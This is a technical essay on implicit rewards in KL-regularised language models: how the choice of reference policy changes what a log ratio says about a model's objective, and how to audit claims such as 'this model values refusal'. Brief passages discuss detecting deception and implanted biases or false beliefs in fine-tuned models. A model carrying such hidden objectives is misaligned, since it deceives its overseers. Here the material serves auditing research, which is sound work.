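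The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84.2 and 88.5 per cent. Joselowitz and colleagues report that these rewards matched the labels slightly better than the original training reward did. Judged by how well they predict the labels, the recovered rewards would therefore be more correct than the reward the models were trained on. That may be a good reason to use them as toxicity filters, but it makes them a less faithful account of the training objective.

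Predictive accuracy also did not single out one reward. The procedure produced a different reward after each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues examined eight of these rewards that performed similarly well. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others gave high rewards to non-toxic ones. They regard this variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task. But it weakens a claim about the model's objective, because the practitioner's needs then determine which objective is attributed to the model. The same problem arises with references when the best choice differs between benchmark sections, as it did for Nous Hermes.

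The best reply is to restrict the search. An analyst could choose the preference data in advance, require one reference for all tasks, and consider only the developer's stored checkpoints. With only three or four candidates, an accidental good match is much less likely. However, the reason for considering only checkpoints is that one of them was probably the reference used in training. The test is then a search for the training reference, and its result is evidence about the model's objective only if the argument for treating that reference as the right one succeeds.

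### No reference

If none of these arguments singles out a reference, the remaining option is to treat the implicit reward as a relation between two models, much as voltage is a relation between two points. On this view, a statement such as "the model's implicit reward for refusing is 0.69" is incomplete without the reference and β.

Christian and colleagues come close to this view. They observe that, under mild conditions, any model can count as the reward-trained version of any other, and they call the log ratio a "relative implicit reward". They applied it to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, although neither model was derived from the other. The resulting reward describes how the two models differ, and no developer optimised it. Dou, Liu and colleagues use a similar idea for training in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025).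 They treat reward modelling as measuring the difference between two policies, so that the reward can guide one policy towards the other. Neither group denies that a privileged reference could exist.

The relation can reveal real differences, but the analyst still has to choose how to summarise it. Both models give most tokens in the vocabulary a tiny probability, and the log ratio can be very large for tokens that neither would realistically produce. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻²⁰, the log ratio is 18.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. To check this score, they trained a copy of Gemma to use ten authority-related words more often. The weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tested.

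On the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score in the direction of Llama (0.50). "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), and the Markdown marker for bold text had the lowest (−0.51). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models from the two families. The marker's score shows that the relation covers formatting habits as well as values. A drawback of the weighting is that it changes the gaps between tokens' scores, so Llama is generally not the optimum for the weighted score, although it is for the plain log ratio with Gemma as the reference.

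One can object that this view only compares a model with another one, when the original question was what the model itself aims at. If a model is trying to deceive its users, that should be true whichever reference policy the analyst chooses.

The reply is that a model's behaviour may support only claims about its reward relative to a reference. For any reference and β, the reward and penalty together reduce to closeness to the model's own distribution, as they did for the two developers. The model's probabilities alone therefore give no reason to prefer one division into reward and reference over another. The model may still have an objective, and other evidence, such as its internal computations or training history, could support a claim about one. Proponents of the relational view are right to ask for that evidence.

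### What an auditor may conclude from one log ratio

Suppose an auditor finds that the final model in the three-response example refuses 20 per cent of the time and its SFT model 10 per cent. With β = 1, the implicit reward for refusing is log 2, or 0.69. The table shows what the auditor could conclude under each view.

| Right reference | Conclusion about refusing | What the auditor also needs |
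|---|---|---|
| Training reference | Training rewarded refusals more than the SFT model's average response | Records showing that the SFT model was the reference, and that training came close to its optimum |
| Base model | None from this ratio; the relevant one is −0.92, so later training as a whole made refusals rarer | The base model |
| Uniform | None from this ratio; refusing is the least probable response, so it has the lowest reward | A decision about how to treat length |
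| Best predictor | None yet | Held-out preferences and a reason to trust them |
| No reference | The final model is twice as likely to refuse as the SFT model | Nothing further |

The entry for the training reference follows from the formula for the optimum. The log ratio is positive only if the refusal's reward exceeds β·log Z(x), which is never below the average reward of responses drawn from the reference. A positive log ratio therefore means that the refusal's reward was above that average, but it doesn't establish that refusals had the highest reward or that the developer wanted more of them in general.

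The statement in the last row only restates the measurement, so an auditor can report it without deciding which view is correct. An auditor who makes a stronger claim should also state the premise that supports it, for example that the SFT model was the training reference.

A response can have a high log ratio even if the model never produces it, as the Hamiltonian-cycle test showed. Razin and colleagues also prove that every correct answer can have an implicit reward at least δ higher than every wrong one even if training multiplied the total probability of correct answers by no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference gave correct answers a total probability of one in a trillion, the trained model could rank all of them above the wrong ones and still produce a correct answer only about twice in a hundred million attempts.

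## Which conclusions survive a change of reference

An auditor who cannot determine which reference is right can still look for conclusions that do not depend on the choice. A comparison between two models does not depend on the reference. No ranking of responses holds for every possible reference, because any reward is the implicit reward for some reference, but some rankings hold for every reference the auditor has reason to consider.

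### Comparing two policies

Suppose an analyst computes the implicit rewards of two policies, π₁ and π₂, with the same reference ρ and the same β. The difference between the rewards is

β·log( π₁(y|x)/ρ(y|x) ) − β·log( π₂(y|x)/ρ(y|x) ) = β·log( π₁(y|x)/π₂(y|x) )

The reference cancels for every response. For example, a second developer's model might give the direct answer a probability of 0.55, the hedged answer 0.35 and the refusal 0.10. For this model and the final model from the three-response example, the table shows how far the refusal's reward exceeds the direct answer's, with β = 1.

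| | SFT reference | Base reference |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 0.88 | −1.14 |
| Second developer's model | 0.09 | −1.93 |
| Difference | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Both models' rewards favour the refusal with the SFT reference, but neither does with the base reference. The final model's reward is more favourable to refusing than the other model's, by the same amount with either reference.

The reference policy ρ cancels only if both implicit rewards are computed with the same β. If the coefficients are β₁ and β₂, a term −(β₁ − β₂)·log ρ remains. But with a common β, two models trained on the same reward with different KL coefficients will appear to have different rewards. The difference in implicit reward therefore describes how the models' behaviour differs, regardless of what the developers rewarded.

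In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use such a comparison to find what fine-tuning changed. They give a fine-tuned model and its base model the same ordinary web text, list the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and then count how often each token appears in these lists. A logit difference equals log(π₁/π₂) plus a number that is the same for every token at that position, so the lists would be the same whichever third model served as the reference.

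In models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Another model had learned false facts about cake baking and Python comments. A variant of the method that sorts tokens into groups found one group for baking and one for code, but also a group that was almost entirely capitalised word fragments from headings in the synthetic training documents. A finding that doesn't depend on the reference can therefore still be about a formatting habit.

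### Pairs on which the references agree

For a fixed policy, changing the reference alters the reward gap between two responses by β times the difference between the references' margins. If the margins are equal, the gap stays the same, even when the references assign the responses different probabilities. For example, one reference might give two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and another 0.0004 and 0.0002. Both have a margin of ln 2, or about 0.69.

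The equal-weight and uniform-token references agree on any pair of responses with the same number of tokens, because both margins are then zero. An analyst who compares only responses of equal length can therefore ignore the difference between the two references.

Two language models rarely have exactly equal margins, but their margins are more likely to be close on a minimal pair, meaning two responses that differ in a single feature. The responses share the same tokens up to the first difference, so the log-probabilities of those tokens cancel. In the earlier calculation for a wrong reference, two unrelated 200-token responses gave an error with a standard deviation of 20, and the reward ranked 58 per cent of pairs correctly. If the responses differ only in their last ten tokens, the standard deviation falls to 4.5 and the share ranked correctly rises to 81 per cent. If they differ only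 in the last token, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the share is 99.8 per cent. These figures assume that training moved the margin by 4 in every case, which may be too much for a one-token difference.

Minimal pairs don't help when the references differ on the feature itself. Matching a refusal and an answer for length and tone removes differences due to those features, but supervised fine-tuning may have changed the probability of refusing, in which case the SFT and base models will still have different margins. A single pair also tests only one wording. Since Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward can rank paraphrases wrongly, an analyst should repeat the comparison in several wordings.

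### Rankings that hold for a set of references

Suppose an analyst has a finite set of admissible references, meaning those that there is some reason to consider. By the flip rule, y₁ has a higher reward than y₂ under all of them exactly when

margin of π > the largest margin of any reference in the set

The comparisons that pass this test form a partial order. If, under every reference, y₁ ranks above y₂ and y₂ ranks above y₃, then y₁ also ranks above y₃. Some pairs may remain unranked.

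In the three-response example, the only ranking that holds with both the SFT model and the base model as reference is the hedged answer above the direct answer. If we add an equal-weight reference, no ranking holds under all three.

A ranking that holds for two references also holds for any blend of them. If the blend multiplies powers of the two distributions, with weights that sum to one, its margin is the weighted average of their margins. If the blend averages their probabilities, its margin lies between theirs. This is useful for models trained in several stages, where the right weights depend on the ratio of the training coefficients. The hedged answer ranks above the direct answer for every ratio between 0 and 1, so an auditor can report that ranking without knowing the coefficients.

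Adding references to the set can only remove rankings that hold under all of them, and if the set contains every distribution, none remain. An auditor should therefore choose the set before seeing the results and give a reason for including each reference. For R1-Zero, the 26 models that served as references during training would be a natural choice. If DeepSeek still has the checkpoints, comparing R1-Zero's margin with the largest of the 26 reference models' margins is tedious but straightforward.

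### How far a reward can move

When the analyst cannot check every pair, a general bound may help. Let D be the largest absolute value of log(ρ/ρ′) over all responses to a prompt. The change-of-reference formula implies that replacing ρ with ρ′ changes each reward by at most β·D. The gap between two rewards can change by at most 2·β·D, because one reward may rise while the other falls, so any gap larger than 2·β·D keeps its sign. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability changes by at most β·D/2, because the slope of σ is at most 1/4.

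In the three-response example, D is 1.61 for the SFT model and the base model, which differ most on the refusal. With β = 1, the bound guarantees that a ranking survives the change of reference only if the reward gap exceeds 3.22. No gap in the example is that large, but the hedged answer still ranks above the direct answer with both references, so a smaller gap doesn't show that a ranking will change.

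For long responses the bound is often too loose to use. If two references differ by up to 0.1 nats on each token, their log-probabilities for a 200-token response can differ by up to 20, and with β = 0.1 a reward gap would have to exceed 4 to be safe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 4 corresponds to a rater who chooses the better response 98 per cent of the time. For the two uniform references, D has no limit unless response length is limited. The bound is most useful when the references are nearly identical, such as two checkpoints saved a short time apart.

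### From no reference to the full reference

An analyst can also include the reference gradually, with the score

log π(y|x) − λ·log π_ref(y|x)

At λ = 0 this is the reference-free reward with β = 1, and at λ = 1 it is the usual log ratio. In between, it is the log ratio to a flattened version of the reference, proportional to π_ref^λ.

For two responses, the gap between the scores is the policy's margin minus λ times the reference's margin. This is a straight line in λ, so each pair changes order at most once, at

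λ = margin of π / margin of π_ref

If this value is below 0 or above 1, the order is the same with no reference, the full reference, or anything in between. The table gives the values for the three-response example, with the SFT model as the reference.

| Pair | Margin of final model | Margin of SFT model | λ at which the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer over refusal | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
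| Direct answer over refusal | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| Direct answer over hedged answer | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The refusal starts in last place, moves above the hedged answer at 0.37 and reaches first place at 0.51. With the base model as the reference, the only change in order is that the hedged answer moves above the direct answer at 0.37. The refusal stays last throughout.

Because each pair changes order at most once, a pair ordered correctly at both λ = 0 and λ = 1 is also ordered correctly at every λ between them. The Mistral model that Liu and colleagues trained with β = 0.1 ordered 71.8 per cent of pairs correctly at λ = 1 and 49.5 per cent at λ = 0, so at least 21.3 per cent must be correct at both ends. With β = 0.005, the accuracies were 76.6 and 70.4 per cent, which raises the minimum to 47.0 per cent. Training with the smaller coefficient thus guarantees a larger share of conclusions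 that hold with or without the reference.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested intermediate values by generating text with contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens by comparing the log-probabilities of two models. It used the scoring rule above, with λ written as 1 − α, and excluded any token whose probability under the policy was less than a tenth of the most likely token's. The policies were two 3-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, and each policy's reference was the same model before DPO.

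A separate reward model gave high scores to text generated with λ between 0.5 and 1, and the scores dropped sharply below 0.5. When stronger models learned from the generated text, values between about 0.5 and 0.7 gave the best results, so subtracting part of the reference was more useful than subtracting none or all of it. This doesn't identify a reference for judging what a model values. In the three-response example, the top-ranked response changes within that range, from the direct answer at λ = 0.5 to the refusal at 0.7.

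### Applying a reward to another model

Two rewards that explain the same policy can have different effects when a developer uses them to train another model. Suppose the developer computes a reward with reference ρ and coefficient β, and then optimises it under a KL penalty with coefficient β′ towards a different reference ρ′. The optimal policy is proportional to

ρ′(y|x) · ( π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) )^(β/β′)

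If ρ′ is the same as ρ and the coefficients are equal, the result is π for any choice of ρ. If ρ′ is different, the result depends on ρ. The table shows the results of applying each checkpoint's version of the reward to the other checkpoint, with equal coefficients.

| | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Base model trained on the SFT-based reward | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
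| SFT model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SFT model trained on the base-based reward | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The SFT-based reward makes refusals more common, while the base-based reward nearly eliminates them, so the claim that the final model's reward encourages refusing does not hold under both references. The claim that the reward is higher for the hedged answer than for the direct answer does hold under both. The ratio of hedged to direct answers rises from 0.25 to 0.30 with one reference and from 0.5 to 1.2 with the other.

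When ρ and ρ′ are the same, the formula is the one given earlier for training a new model on an implicit reward, and the reference drops out only when the ratio w = β/β′ is 1. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives this for any reference that gives every token a positive probability. In the three-response example, the SFT and base references both give a refusal rate of 20 per cent at w = 1, but at w = 1.25 the rate is 23 per cent with the SFT reference and 15 per cent with the base reference.

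*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. In ordinary distillation, w = 1, so the choice of reference doesn't change the objective. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Yang and colleagues had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The same model before this training served as both the student and the reference. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the teacher averaged 46.0 per cent, a student trained with w = 1 averaged 46.5, and a student trained with w = 1.25 averaged 48.0. At w = 1.5, training could become unstable.

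They also compared two references for a smaller student with 1.7 billion parameters. Using the teacher's earlier version as the reference gave consistently better results than using the student's initial version. They argue that the ratio of the teacher to the small student is noisier because it includes differences in knowledge and capacity between the two base models. Here the change-of-reference term hurts the student in practice, since the student learns from it along with the effects of the teacher's training.

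Other developers use more than one reference. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses the student's initial post-trained version in one method and its pretrained base model in another. With w = 1.25, the first method adds 0.25·log(teacher/reference) to the ordinary distillation signal for each token, so the reference affects only this added term.

### Experiments that transfer log ratios

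Moving a log ratio from one model to another goes back to Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues' *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). To avoid the compute needed to fine-tune a large model, they multiplied the large base model's probabilities by the ratio of a small fine-tuned model's probabilities to those of its base model. This is the transfer formula with equal coefficients. They applied it one token at a time, so the result only approximates the optimum for whole responses.

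The tests used three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon), 256 prompts from each of two data sets, and GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large base model with a small model's log ratio achieved nearly 70 per cent of the large fine-tuned model's gain in factual accuracy over the small one. Combining a small base model with a large model's log ratio mostly improved helpfulness. These results suggest that the log ratio carried much of what the models learned about following instructions during fine-tuning, while factual knowledge came largely from the base model.

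*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did the same with reinforcement learning on mathematics. It added the logit changes from a small Qwen2.5 model to a larger base model and compared the result with training the larger model directly. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. The recovery rate is the share of the improvement from direct training that the transfer achieved.

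| Source of the logit changes | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 recovery | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.6 | – | 3.3 | – |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 73.7 | 40.2% | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 79.0 | 81.9% | 16.4 | 53.9% |
| 14-billion-parameter model | 80.7 | 95.3% | 18.3 | 61.7% |
| Direct training at 32 billion | 81.3 | – | 27.6 | – |

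The smallest source model was trained with a different prompt, which may explain part of its low recovery rate. But the changes from the 7-billion-parameter model also transferred better to a 14-billion-parameter base model than to the 32-billion-parameter one on five of six benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a large difference in capability between the source and target models weakens the transfer.

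They suggest why it works as well as it does. When they fed 50 solutions from the trained 32-billion-parameter model to untrained models of three sizes, each model's most likely next token matched the solution at more than 95 per cent of positions. Training had changed the most likely token in only a few places, often where the trained model was checking its work or trying another approach.

According to *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), adding a small model's logit difference to a large model can reproduce the target exactly only if the large model and the target differ linearly in their logits. In terms of rewards, the small model's log ratio must be equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the one that direct training would have produced. A recovery rate is therefore evidence of how far the two rewards agree, but it is indirect because it measures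 only the accuracy of the answers.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* transfers the log ratio through training data. The two 3-billion-parameter models generated responses by contrastive decoding, and stronger models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on those responses, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table shows average scores across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts.

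| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary responses from the DPO-trained weak model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuned on contrastive responses | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuned on contrastive responses, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |
| The same two stages, with a weak model from the other family | 51.7 | 42.8 |

Subtracting the reference during decoding made the responses much better training data, though greedy decoding and a repetition penalty may also have contributed. The gains barely changed when the weak model came from another family. A rival method that trains the strong model directly on the weak model's log ratio reduced the scores to 25.6 and 18.1. That method normally uses outside responses, but the researchers used the weak model's own, which they acknowledge hurts the method.

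In their multilingual study of Llama 3, Yang and colleagues applied the log ratio from an English-trained model to other languages instead of other models. GPT-4o agreed with this implicit reward on 66 per cent of response pairs when they paired each response with the English instruction. Agreement was 59 per cent when the instruction was in the same language as the response, and 52 per cent when they translated the responses into English. The comparison favours the English instruction because they had used that version of the reward to select the pairs. It still shows that a reward can depend on the prompt's wording while the reference stays fixed.

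These results are good evidence that a log ratio contains information about what training changed and that is useful away from the original reference, but weak evidence about which reference is right. When ρ′ equals ρ, the transfer formula returns π for any ρ, so transfer can easily succeed between similar base models, such as those in the same family. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues compared several references for the same fine-tuned model. A more demanding test would be to apply the rewards from several references to a base model that differs from all of them and check which effects the rewards have in common.

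### Checking a claim about refusals

Suppose an auditor wants to check the claim "this model values refusal". The results above suggest the following procedure.

1. Restate the claim as a comparison between responses to the same prompt, such as refusing and answering directly. Write pairs for many prompts, match them for length and style, and vary the wording.
2. List the admissible references and the reason for including each, before computing any rewards.
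3. Compute the margin of the policy and of every reference for each pair. Report the share of pairs on which the policy's margin for the refusal exceeds all the reference margins. This step doesn't require β.
4. For the other pairs, record which references disagree and the value of λ at which the order changes.
5. If the claim is that one model values refusal more than another does, compare the two policies' margins directly and leave out the reference.
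6. If a suitable base model is available, apply each version of the reward to it and check whether refusals become more common every time.

In the three-response example, the final model's margin for the refusal over the direct answer is larger than the SFT model's, but not larger than the equal-weight reference's or the base model's. Even with the SFT model as the reference, the refusal ranks higher only when λ is above 0.51. The auditor should therefore reject the general claim and report only that training after the SFT stage made refusals more likely relative to direct answers.

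## Observations that would fix the reference

The procedure for checking a claim about refusals can leave several admissible references. The finished model alone isn't enough to choose between them, because for any reward there is a reference that makes the model optimal. Theorems from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, show which further observations narrow the set of possible rewards. But they assume a known regulariser (the entropy bonus or KL penalty in the objective), so they don't settle the choice of reference. Observing two models trained on the same reward with different KL coefficients would settle it.

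### What one policy determines

Without a regulariser, behaviour reveals very little about rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so they study an agent that maximises reward plus β times entropy. In each state s, the agent picks an action a, receives reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of each later step.

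Let V(s) be the best total of reward and entropy that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The optimal policy satisfies

β·log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ·E[ V(s′) ] − V(s)

and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[ V(s′) ]

In Theorem 1, Cao and colleagues state that any function of the state can take the place of V here. For each such function, exactly one reward makes π optimal and has that function as its value. The theorem assumes that the policy gives every action a positive probability and that the analyst knows the exact policy, β, γ and the transition probabilities. The analyst then knows the reward except for the last two terms, which come from a function of the state called a potential. Setting the potential to zero leaves β·log π.

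Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are n·k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The missing n numbers are the values of V, one per state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the ambiguity with an agent that moves from A to B, which it may do because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

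Economists reached this result first. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who studied people choosing repeatedly among a few options. In such models, each option's value includes a random shock that the person sees but the economist does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, the choice probabilities match those of the entropy-regularised agent.

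### The theorem applied to text

For a language model, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Shehab and colleagues give a version of the theorem for a fixed number of steps, with a value of zero after the last one, and it also covers γ = 1. In that case, adding up the token rewards cancels the potential at every position except the first:

β·log π(y|x) + V(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so all the rewards the theorem allows are equivalent for whole responses. The W terms in the endogenous reward cancelled for the same reason.

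The potential still matters for unfinished text. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers raters who compare partial chains of reasoning. The total for a partial answer contains −V for the text written so far, so changing the potential can reverse the ranking of two partial answers.

The discount factor γ also affects how whole responses rank. With γ below 1, the potential still cancels from the discounted total, leaving a discounted sum of token log-probabilities. Suppose the two tokens of one answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and those of another have 0.2 and 0.3. With β = 1 and no discounting, the totals are −3.00 and −2.81, so the second answer ranks higher. With γ = 0.5, they are −1.84 and −2.21, so the first ranks higher. An analyst therefore has to know γ as well, and van der Laan and colleagues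 assume it is known.

Economists often remove the potential by declaring the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, Kang explains, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost the economist specifies in advance. For text, an analyst could declare that the end-of-response marker always has a reward of zero. With γ = 1 this gives V(s) = −β·log π(end|s), and the reward for any other token becomes

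β·log( π(a|s) · π(end|s′) / π(end|s) )

The convention determines how much credit each token gets, but it does not change the ranking of whole responses.

### The regulariser that the theorem assumes

The formula contains log π because the regulariser is entropy. Kim and colleagues prove the counterpart for a KL penalty towards a reference:

r(s, a) = β·log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − γ·E[ V(s′) ]

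No potential can compensate for a wrong reference, because rewards that differ only by a potential have the same optimal policy. For any two references ρ and ρ′, under an entropy bonus with β = 1, the optimal policies for the rewards log ρ and log ρ′ are ρ and ρ′ respectively. If these rewards differed only by a potential, the two references would therefore be identical.

The economists' model contains the same assumption in another form. Adding log ρ(a|s) to the mean of an option's Gumbel shock multiplies that option's odds by ρ(a|s), exactly as a reference policy would. An economist who gives all shocks the same distribution is therefore using the equal-weight reference. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) makes the choice explicit by defining entropy relative to a reference measure on the actions. Its examples are equal weights for a finite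 set of actions and ordinary length or volume for continuous actions.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference between the average total rewards of two policies starting from the same state does not depend on the potential, because the potential adds the same amount to both. However, this difference still depends on the reference. In the three-response example, when the SFT model is the reference, the final model's implicit reward averages 0.27 over the base model's responses and −0.04 over the SFT model's, so the base model's behaviour scores higher. When the base model is the reference, the averages are −0.26 and 0.37, so the SFT model's behaviour scores higher.

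More elaborate algorithms have the same problem. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a trained policy's. Kang shows that even at the training optimum, the classifier yields log π, which an analyst who can access a language model's probabilities already has.

### A second environment or discount factor

Observing a second agent with the same reward can remove the potential. Cao and colleagues (Theorem 2) show that if two agents differ enough in their discount factors or in how their actions change the state, only one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check whether they differ enough. For n states, a matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities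 must have rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, the condition is that the actions lead to sufficiently different states.

Rolland and colleagues also note that no number of agents is enough when part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does for a farmer. A prompt fits this case because it stays the same whatever the model writes. A language model's reward can therefore be determined only up to an added function of the prompt.

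Apart from that term, two discount factors would determine every token's reward if the reference were known. Suppose a developer trained two models on the same token rewards with the same β and reference but with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives

β·log( π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s) ) = γ₁·V₁(s′) − γ₂·V₂(s′) − V₁(s) + V₂(s)

The value is zero after the end marker, so the equation for that marker gives V₂(s) − V₁(s) at every position where the response could stop. The equations for the other tokens then give γ₁·V₁(s′) − γ₂·V₂(s′). The two differences together determine both values at every position after the prompt.

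The reference does not appear in this equation because both models share it and it cancels. The analyst therefore learns the potential but nothing about π_ref. The same happens with two environments. Ordinary text generation has no second environment, since adding a token always has the same effect. A model that uses tools could face two versions of a tool, but the theorem needs an optimal policy for each version. A deployed model keeps its weights when a tool changes, so the developer would have to train a second model.

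### Two policies with different KL coefficients

Suppose instead that the developer trains two policies from the same reference on the same reward r, one with coefficient β₁ and the other with β₂. If both reach the optimum, then

log π₁(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β₁ − log Z₁(x)

log π₂(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β₂ − log Z₂(x)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the reference:

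log π₁(y|x) − log π₂(y|x) = (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)·r(x, y) + a term that depends on the prompt alone

If two policies are trained from the same reference on the same reward but with different KL coefficients, the log ratio of their probabilities equals the reward, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. Knowing which coefficient is smaller gives the sign of the scale factor, because the policy with the smaller coefficient moves further towards the rewarded responses.

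Multiplying each equation by its own coefficient before subtracting removes the reward instead:

log π_ref(y|x) = ( β₁·log π₁(y|x) − β₂·log π₂(y|x) ) / (β₁ − β₂) + a term that depends on the prompt alone

If we plot the policy's margin for a pair of responses against 1/β, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the reward gap and whose intercept is the reference's margin. Two policies with different values of β determine the line, and a third can be used to test whether the relationship is linear.

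The three-response example can be used to check this. The base model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to the direct answer, the hedged answer and the refusal. The final model is the optimal policy for rewards of 0.22, 1.10 and −0.92 with β = 1. Training the same base model on the same rewards with β = 0.5 gives the second policy in the table.

| | Policy with β = 1 | Policy with β = 0.5 | Log ratio, second to first | First policy squared, divided by second | Normalised |
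|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.500 | 0.389 | −0.25 | 0.642 | 0.4 |
| Hedged answer | 0.300 | 0.561 | 0.63 | 0.161 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.200 | 0.050 | −1.39 | 0.802 | 0.5 |

The log ratios equal the rewards minus a constant, 0.47, so the two are equivalent. With these coefficients, the formula for the reference reduces to 2·log π₁ − log π₂, which is the logarithm of the fifth column. Normalising that column gives the base model. For a real language model, the same formula gives the reference's margin between any two responses, which is enough to rank them.

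Only a difference in the coefficient has this effect. The table lists what an analyst learns from two optimal policies that differ in one respect.

| What differs | What the log ratio of the two policies gives, up to a prompt term | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | The reward times (1/β₁ − 1/β₂) | The scale, if the coefficients are unknown |
| Reference | The log ratio of the two references | The reward |
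| Reward | The difference between the rewards, divided by β | The reference |

Changing the sampling temperature does not create a usable second policy. An analyst who treats two temperatures, each applied to whole-response probabilities, as two KL coefficients will find a reward proportional to log π and a reference that gives every response equal weight, whatever reference the developer used.

### When the coefficients are unknown

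The formula for the reference depends on the coefficients only through their ratio κ = β₁/β₂. For preference-trained models, the recorded β may be the KL coefficient divided by an unknown noise scale, but this scale cancels from the ratio if the same raters supplied the data for both runs.

If even κ is unknown, the possible references form a single curve. The table shows some of them for the two policies above.

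| κ | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Every reference on the curve gives the same reward up to a positive factor, so the hedged answer always ranks first and the refusal last.

An analyst can test candidate checkpoints without knowing either coefficient. If a candidate is the correct reference, the first policy's margin differs from the candidate's by Δr/β₁ and the second policy's by Δr/β₂. The ratio of the first difference to the second is therefore β₂/β₁ for every pair of responses with different rewards. With the base model as the candidate, the ratio is 0.5 for all three pairs. With the SFT model, it is 0.17 for the direct answer over the hedged answer and −3.3 for the direct answer over the refusal, so the SFT model cannot be the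 reference. The test needs at least three responses to the same prompt because a single pair gives only one ratio.

### Sources of error

The derivation assumes that both policies reach the optimum. If each has some error in its margin, the error in the recovered reference margin is

( κ × error of the first policy − error of the second ) / (κ − 1)

If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the recovered margin is 1.1 times a single policy's when κ is 10, 2.2 times when κ is 2 and about 15 times when κ is 1.1. It is therefore better to use coefficients that are far apart. However, a very small coefficient can make training unstable, as it did in the sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan.

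If both runs share an error, for example because the network cannot represent some distinction, the error cancels from the log ratio of the two policies but remains in full in the recovered reference.

The formula returns the wrong reference if the two policies have made unequal progress toward their optima. If the second policy in the example had covered only three quarters of the distance, the formula would return reference probabilities of 0.48, 0.18 and 0.34 instead of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The reward would still have the right order. The order could reverse if the policy with the smaller coefficient had moved less than the other, as happened at very small coefficients in Kruzhilov's experiments.

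Some models expose only their outputs, so the analyst has to estimate probabilities by counting samples. With 1,000 samples from each policy in the example, refusals would appear about 200 times in one set and 50 times in the other. The unnormalised reference weight for refusing would then have a standard error of about 19 per cent. A response with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear.

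The formulas hold only for individual responses, but an analyst who is counting responses may be tempted to group them into categories such as "refusals". Suppose a category contains two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 0 and 1. The category's apparent reward then depends on the KL coefficient. It is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.72 at β = 0.5.

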